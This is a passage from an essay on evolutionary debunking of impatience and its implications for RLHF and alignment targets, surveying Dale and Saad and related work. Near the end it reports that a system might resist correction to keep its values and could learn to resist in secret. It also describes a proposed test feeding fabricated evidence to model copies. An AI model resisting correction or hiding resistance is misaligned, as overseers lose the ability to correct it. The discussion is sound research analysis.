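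Debunking can still make a modest difference to someone who accepts that there are facts about what is worth caring about. If she finds the complaint about arbitrariness persuasive, and hesitates only because taking the early cookie feels natural, learning why it feels natural should reduce her hesitation. It should also reduce her confidence in any strong feeling on the other side, such as the disapproval many people feel towards those who don't save.

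### A preference that has outlived its setting

Evolution supports a different criticism of near bias that avoids most of these problems. People evolved to like sugar when ripe fruit was scarce and nourishing, but now that sugar is easy to buy, the same liking makes them ill. We can criticize the liking because it no longer does them good by a standard they accept, without claiming that it is unjustified or that it misses some truth about value.

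Villmoare criticises impatience in this way. He says that people could make reliable investments in most areas of life only after complex agricultural societies appeared, 5,000 to 7,000 years ago, and that civilisation has changed much faster than inherited behaviour. A forager who refused to wait ten weeks for twice as much food may have chosen sensibly. Someone who takes half her pension today, when the full amount would be safe if she waited, may be responding as though it could rot. Villmoare thinks this can happen even when she understands the consequences, because the instinct overwhelms what she knows.

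This mismatch argument has three premises. The person wants some end, such as security in old age. Her tendency evolved in conditions where it promoted that end or something close to it. The tendency frustrates that end in her present conditions. It follows that she has a reason to resist the tendency. Even a Humean can agree, because the criticism applies only to her means.

The argument does not need the evolutionary premise. If someone wants security and her spending habit undermines it, she has a reason to change the habit whether she inherited it from foragers or picked it up from her flatmates. The history is useful mainly as evidence, because it helps explain why the habit persists when she can see the harm it does, and it suggests where to look for similar habits.

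However, a choice is a mistake only if it conflicts with the person's own goals, not merely with what her desires evolved to achieve. Contraception prevents the reproduction that sexual desire evolved to bring about, but people who use it aren't making a mistake. When Villmoare tells Advanced Science News that people tend to make poor choices between the short and long term, he must mean poor by the standard of what people want, because some of those choices may be excellent for leaving descendants.

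It must also be true that her conditions have changed. *Uncertainty about future payoffs makes impatience rational* (2017) argues that humans adapted to uncertainty in the unstable climate of the Pleistocene, the period that includes the last ice ages. A casual worker whose hours change every week and whose savings go on the next emergency faces uncertainty like the forager's, so the tendency may still be useful to her.

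Changing the person is only one way to address a mismatch. Villmoare suggests making long-term choices cheaper and their benefits more predictable and obvious. His example is the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010. Before it, someone who left a job to start a business could lose health cover for the whole family, so staying was safer. The law gave people another way to stay insured, which made it less risky to start a business without requiring anyone to become more patient.

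The argument is most convincing where a person's impatience rests on an expectation that has become false. If a woman wants her money now because some part of her expects it to disappear, evidence that it is safe gives her a reason to wait that she can check for herself. The argument is harder to apply to the gym-goer. On Monday evening she still wants to be fit, as she did on Sunday, and her ancestors may have done well to rest whenever they could. But she also wants to rest, and if she knows what she gives up by leaving and still gives more weight to comfort tonight, the mismatch argument gives her no reason to stay.

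## What evolutionary debunking would require of systems trained on human judgements

Developers may have to deal with evolutionary debunking even if they reject it. A user might present an assistant with the argument against near bias, and the assistant might then change its advice about exercise or saving. A developer who finds the argument only partly convincing also has some reason to trust raters' impatience less. A 2024 working paper by Dale and Saad connected such arguments with alignment, the task of getting AI systems to act on appropriate values. They mainly had in mind systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, but they expect much of their analysis to apply to weaker ones. Nobody seems to have published a reply to the paper.

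### What a system could aim at

Dale and Saad distinguish four kinds of target for alignment. The last column of the table applies their distinction to the gym-goer.

| Target | Example | For the gym-goer's assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychological | People's preferences, as they are or as they would be with full information | What she prefers on Monday, or would prefer on reflection |
| Procedural | The result of a referendum | A policy on holding people to their plans, which users vote on |
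| Direct normative | Benefiting all sentient beings | Making her life go best, with every day counting equally |
| Indirect normative | Whatever the true moral theory endorses | Whatever weight the correct theory of rationality gives to nearness |

The kinds overlap, since a preference that someone would reach by a set process of reflection is both psychological and procedural. RLHF normally aims at people's preferences, partly because researchers already know how to measure them, but Dale and Saad warn that a convenient target may be the wrong one. They also think the right target may depend on what a system can do. An assistant that affects only its user may reasonably follow her preferences, while a system that could shape humanity's future shouldn't follow one person's whims.

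Debunking arguments can affect all of these targets. They can rule out a normative target, or they can lower confidence in its rivals and so bring back one that developers had dismissed. They can affect a psychological target if people want their assistants to consider the best evidence, including evidence about where people's preferences came from. With a procedural target, they might change how people vote or whose preferences should count. They might even cast doubt on the procedure itself, if people's sense of fairness evolved because it helped them cooperate.

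### Why an unsound argument can still matter

Suppose an engineer's values are all correct, but her evidence misleadingly suggests that their evolutionary origins discredit them all. Dale and Saad think she shouldn't simply build those values into a system. An argument can lower her confidence, and so change what it is reasonable for her to do, even if it contains a mistake she hasn't found.

A debunking argument against every value would leave a developer no value to rely on when correcting the others. The argument against near bias is much narrower. A developer who accepted it could still trust raters about what is painful or pleasant and change only the weight they give to delay. Dale and Saad also suggest using a system only where the disputed value makes no difference. A developer who couldn't work out the right weight could do this, for example by letting an assistant help with recipes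 but not pensions.

Dale and Saad doubt that constructivism, the view held by Street and others that a person's reasons depend on her own attitudes, fully protects a system built on people's attitudes from evolutionary debunking. Suppose the moral facts are whatever people's attitudes would settle into after reflection with full information, and someone believes that wasting food is always wrong. If certain facts about evolution would make her drop this belief on reflection, then evidence for those facts is evidence against the belief. Similarly, if the gym-goer learned that her reluctance on Monday came from a forager's rough way of counting time, she might disown it because its origin counted against it by her own standards.

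Many theories that base morality on attitudes also try to allow for moral error and progress, so debunkers can argue that evolution caused some of the errors. The claim that morality depends on our attitudes is also open to doubt, since evolution could have misled people about what morality is. A developer can't settle the matter by adopting constructivism just because it would make the job easier.

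### Acting on 40% credence

A developer who is unsure whether a debunking argument works needs a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. Dale and Saad discuss the rule My Favorite Theory, under which people follow whichever theory they rationally find most credible. They contrast it with weighting each theory's verdict by the theory's probability and by how much is at stake, as people do with ordinary risks. They also mention externalism, the view that what someone should do doesn't depend on her evidence, though this gives a developer in doubt little practical help.

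Dale and Saad don't apply these rules to raters' discounting, but doing so shows how much the rules' results can differ. Suppose a developer gives 40% credence to the view that the evolutionary debunking of near bias succeeds, so every day should count equally. He gives the other 60% to the view that the gym-goer's Monday preference needs no correction. On Monday, exercising is worth 14 more than going home if every day counts equally, but 1 less by her own discounting.

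Under My Favorite Theory, the developer leaves her Monday label alone. Under expected-value weighting, the value of exercising is

0.4 × 14 − 0.6 × 1 = 5

so he should train the assistant to encourage it. Any credence in the first view above 1/15, or about 7%, would give the same answer. The 40% is probably too generous, since debunking near bias only removes some of the support for it and doesn't prove that every day counts equally. But if he halved the figure to 20%, exercising would still come out ahead by 2.

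The calculation treats a unit of value as equal on both views, and Dale and Saad list such comparisons between theories as one of the difficulties for this approach. If the developer instead decided that each view had an equal amount at stake, he would follow the 60% view. He has also left out any loss from overriding her. If the second view counted disrespect for her choice as a loss of more than about 8.3 units, he should again leave the label alone.

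Expected-value weighting gives a benefit t steps away the weight 0.4 + 0.6/(1 + t), which never falls below 0.4. For benefits as distant as a pension, a modest credence in time neutrality would have a very large effect on the advice. These weights also produce preference reversals, even though the developer would be using them to address doubts about near bias. An assistant using them would recommend 8 units now over 10 a step later, because the 10 would count for only 7. If both rewards came one step later, it would recommend the 10, which would count for 6, over the 8, which would count for 5.6.

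### Why ordinary ratings don't teach the response

Raters could in principle teach a system how to respond to debunking arguments, but Dale and Saad doubt that developers could collect suitable data. Experts disagree about the arguments and tend to call them plausible or implausible without saying what anyone should do differently.

Ratings on everyday tasks wouldn't fill the gap. RLHF works well where judging a performance is easier than giving one. People who can't do a backflip can still recognise one, and about a thousand of their comparisons were enough to train a simulated robot to do one. Far fewer people can recognise a good response to a debunking argument. Dale and Saad think it would be foolhardy to base an important decision on how an adult untrained in these arguments would react to one.

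Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) faces the same shortage of data. Even if an algorithm inferred someone's values perfectly from her behaviour, the system could still abandon those values after encountering an argument that they were products of evolution. Splitting the problem among copies of a model wouldn't help much either. A copy could check whether an argument was logically valid, but the difficult questions about ethics and evidence depend on one another, so they are hard to divide.

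Developers probably can't keep debunking arguments away from a capable system. The premises are scattered through the text it learns from, and it could find them online later. If developers removed the premises and the system noticed, it might conclude that the arguments were good. A system that first encountered the arguments after release might change its values when its developers were no longer training it.

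A system trained to accept some debunking arguments may learn too general a lesson. Dale and Saad imagine one that learns to reject favouritism towards humans because that favouritism grew out of tribal loyalty, and then rejects people's special concern for friends and family. Similarly, a system that learned to discard near bias as a product of evolution might discard a user's concern for her own future, which also has an evolutionary explanation.

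Dale and Saad report no experiments, so all of this is conjecture. The internet text used to train assistants almost certainly includes debunking arguments, so an assistant is unlikely to encounter them for the first time after release. But its training may never have covered how to respond when a user presses such an argument.

Because of these risks, Dale and Saad would prefer a system to update its values too little rather than too much. A bad response to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, whereas a dangerous system would still be dangerous for other reasons even if it responded correctly. They therefore think changes should be rare and correctable, and suggest training systems to ask a human before any high-stakes action. They admit that a system may resist correction, because many values give it a reason to preserve them, and that punishing visible resistance may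 teach it to resist in secret.

This asymmetry is weaker for advice about discounting, because an assistant that wrongly keeps telling people to rest also does harm, spread over many users and many evenings. The case for making changes correctable still holds, so a developer who reduces the weight of Monday labels should keep the original labels and a model trained on them, in case the change was a mistake.

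### A parliament of AI systems

Dale and Saad set four requirements for a safer design:

- Sensitivity: it works for highly capable systems that know about debunking arguments and respond to them.
- Conservatism: if it errs, it changes its values too little.
- Corrigibility: human overseers can correct its mistaken responses.
- Competitiveness: it doesn't cost so much more than unsafe designs that nobody uses it.

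One proposal is a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which developers could create by varying the members' design, training data, fine-tuning or instructions. Members would vote, and the parliament would act only with a high level of agreement, perhaps unanimity. Overseers could update the members to correct mistakes. A debunking argument might mislead some members, but it should rarely mislead all of them, so most mistakes would be failures to act.

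In one proposed test, developers would tune three copies of GPT-4 to argue as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. They would give the copies fabricated evidence that humans evolved to believe early death is bad regardless of whether that belief is true. The copies would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was hypothetical. A single vote against the killing would be enough to pass the test.

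The design's safety depends on how independent its members' mistakes are. If each of three members had a 10% chance of being wrongly persuaded, all three would be misled in one vote in a thousand if their errors were independent, but in one in ten if they always made the same mistake. Three copies of one model are therefore a poor choice. Since pretraining seems to determine much of a model's pattern of bias, the members should probably be separately pretrained models.

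Dale and Saad acknowledge that the design suits only decisions where waiting is safe, which excludes combat and motorway driving. The design also needs several systems to consider each decision, although they think this takes few resources compared with training a model. They leave it to experiments to show whether the design would work for anything besides debunking arguments.

Failing to act would also have a downside in the gym-goer's case. If a parliament had to decide whether to correct her labels and couldn't agree, both labels would stay in the data, and the assistant would go on encouraging her to buy a membership and then skip the exercise.

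### Treating evolution as the source of human values

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws nearly the opposite lesson from evolution. It proposes defining "human values" as the preferences about outcomes that people evolved to have, so that advanced AI systems can study those values and serve them better. On this view, an evolutionary origin explains why a preference is a human value and does not discredit it.

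Debunkers usually assume that there is a truth about value that evolution could have missed. The post sets aside whether such a truth exists and treats AI as a tool that engineers should design for people's benefit. Someone who accepted the post's proposal could still agree with Dale and Saad that evolved values might miss an independent moral truth, if one exists.

The proposal does little to settle disputes about discounting. The post says that evolved intuitions rank only some outcomes. They count against human extinction, for example, but leave many other choices open. The gym-goer's choice is probably one of these, since her wish to be fit and her wish to rest both have evolutionary explanations. Some evolved tastes, such as the taste for sugar, harm people in modern conditions. The post notes that in such cases societies let people do as they like when little is at stake, and add warnings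 and social pressure as the stakes rise. For serious cases with no easy fix, it recommends something close to coherent extrapolated volition. The decision then depends again on people's considered judgement, and evolutionary psychology mainly helps to explain why they have the bias.

Philosophers have long objected to deriving values from facts about people, which is known as the naturalistic fallacy. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, 2018) applies this objection to AI alignment and favours anchoring systems in concepts of intrinsic value. Evolutionary psychology only describes what people value, and choosing to build those values into a system is a further step. People also evolved to favour their own group and to compete for status, and anyone who wants to leave those tendencies out needs some standard besides their evolutionary origin.

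The science may not be ready for this role either. The post's author concedes that hypotheses in the field are easier to propose than to test. Moore, Witherington and colleagues (2022), in *How Deep Do We Have to Go to Rehabilitate Evolutionary Psychology?*, argue that the central tenets of what they call narrow evolutionary psychology are incompatible with taking psychological development seriously. Several evolutionary models of discounting also predict much less impatience than experiments find. A system that relied on those models couldn't determine whether the rest of a rater's impatience was an evolved value, an error or a response to her circumstances.

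Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also traces values to natural selection but treats them as fallible stand-ins for survival and reproduction. An animal spits out a bitter berry because bitterness often signals poison, but it may still eat a poisonous fruit that tastes sweet. Selection removes animals that make such mistakes systematically. Language models acquire human preferences from text and RLHF, but their survival doesn't depend on those preferences. Heylighen thinks they have no drives of their own and so no wish to dominate people. He also thinks their acquired preferences are less persistent than evolved ones. If he is right about persistence, a persuasive argument might change a model's preferences more easily than a person's, which would make Dale and Saad's worry more serious.

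### Starting from principles instead of behaviour

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to distrust observed behaviour that don't depend on the behaviour's origin. The researchers call alignment empirical when it targets what people do, and prescriptive when developers state principles in advance. They advise against empirical alignment before release, including RLHF, because it gives a model biases that developers can't later separate from the rest of what it has learned.

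Some of these biases come from who answers, since people who agree to take part in a survey often differ from those who refuse. Other biases come from how people answer, such as a tendency to pick the first option on a list. Collecting more answers in the same way won't remove either kind. People's preferences can also change in response to the system that learns from them. If an assistant tells the gym-goer for months that resting is fine, she may come to rate such advice more highly, and her ratings will seem to confirm it.

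Rodemann and colleagues think people are better at stating principles of rational choice than at following them. Most people agree that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, but many break this rule, especially when there are many options. One prescriptive method prevents this by inferring answers. Once someone has chosen A over B and B over C, the program records that she prefers A to C without having her compare them.

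The method guarantees consistency, but the order of the questions can determine the result. Suppose someone would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the program asks the first two questions, it ranks A highest. If it asks the last two, it ranks B highest. A similar program for choices over time could ask the gym-goer on Sunday and infer her answer for Monday, so she would appear consistent only because nobody had asked her again just before the exercise.

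In their case study, Rodemann and colleagues compare two methods of choosing each next word when GPT-2 XL, a model much older than current assistants, generates text. On a measure of resemblance to human writing, which they count as empirical, the first method scored 87.2 and the second 82.8. On a prescriptive measure that rewards coherence and variety, the first scored 82.2 and the second 89.7. Human evaluators preferred the second method, and between 57% and 73% found it more coherent, depending on the type of text.

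This is evidence that imitating human writing can produce worse text than aiming for a stated quality. It is weaker evidence against RLHF, because the researchers judged the text by which version people preferred, and RLHF collects the same kind of preferences. Rodemann and colleagues don't want to abandon such data altogether, and they accept that models built without it might fail to serve people's needs.

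Principles would also be harder to agree on for discounting than for simple rankings. A rule against preference reversals would not settle the discount rate, and a rule that every day counts equally would overrule people who have thought about it and disagree. Dale and Saad's point about evolution applies here too, since people's sense of which principles are rational also has an evolutionary history. A developer who replaced raters' choices with principles would still rely on someone's judgement that the principles were right.
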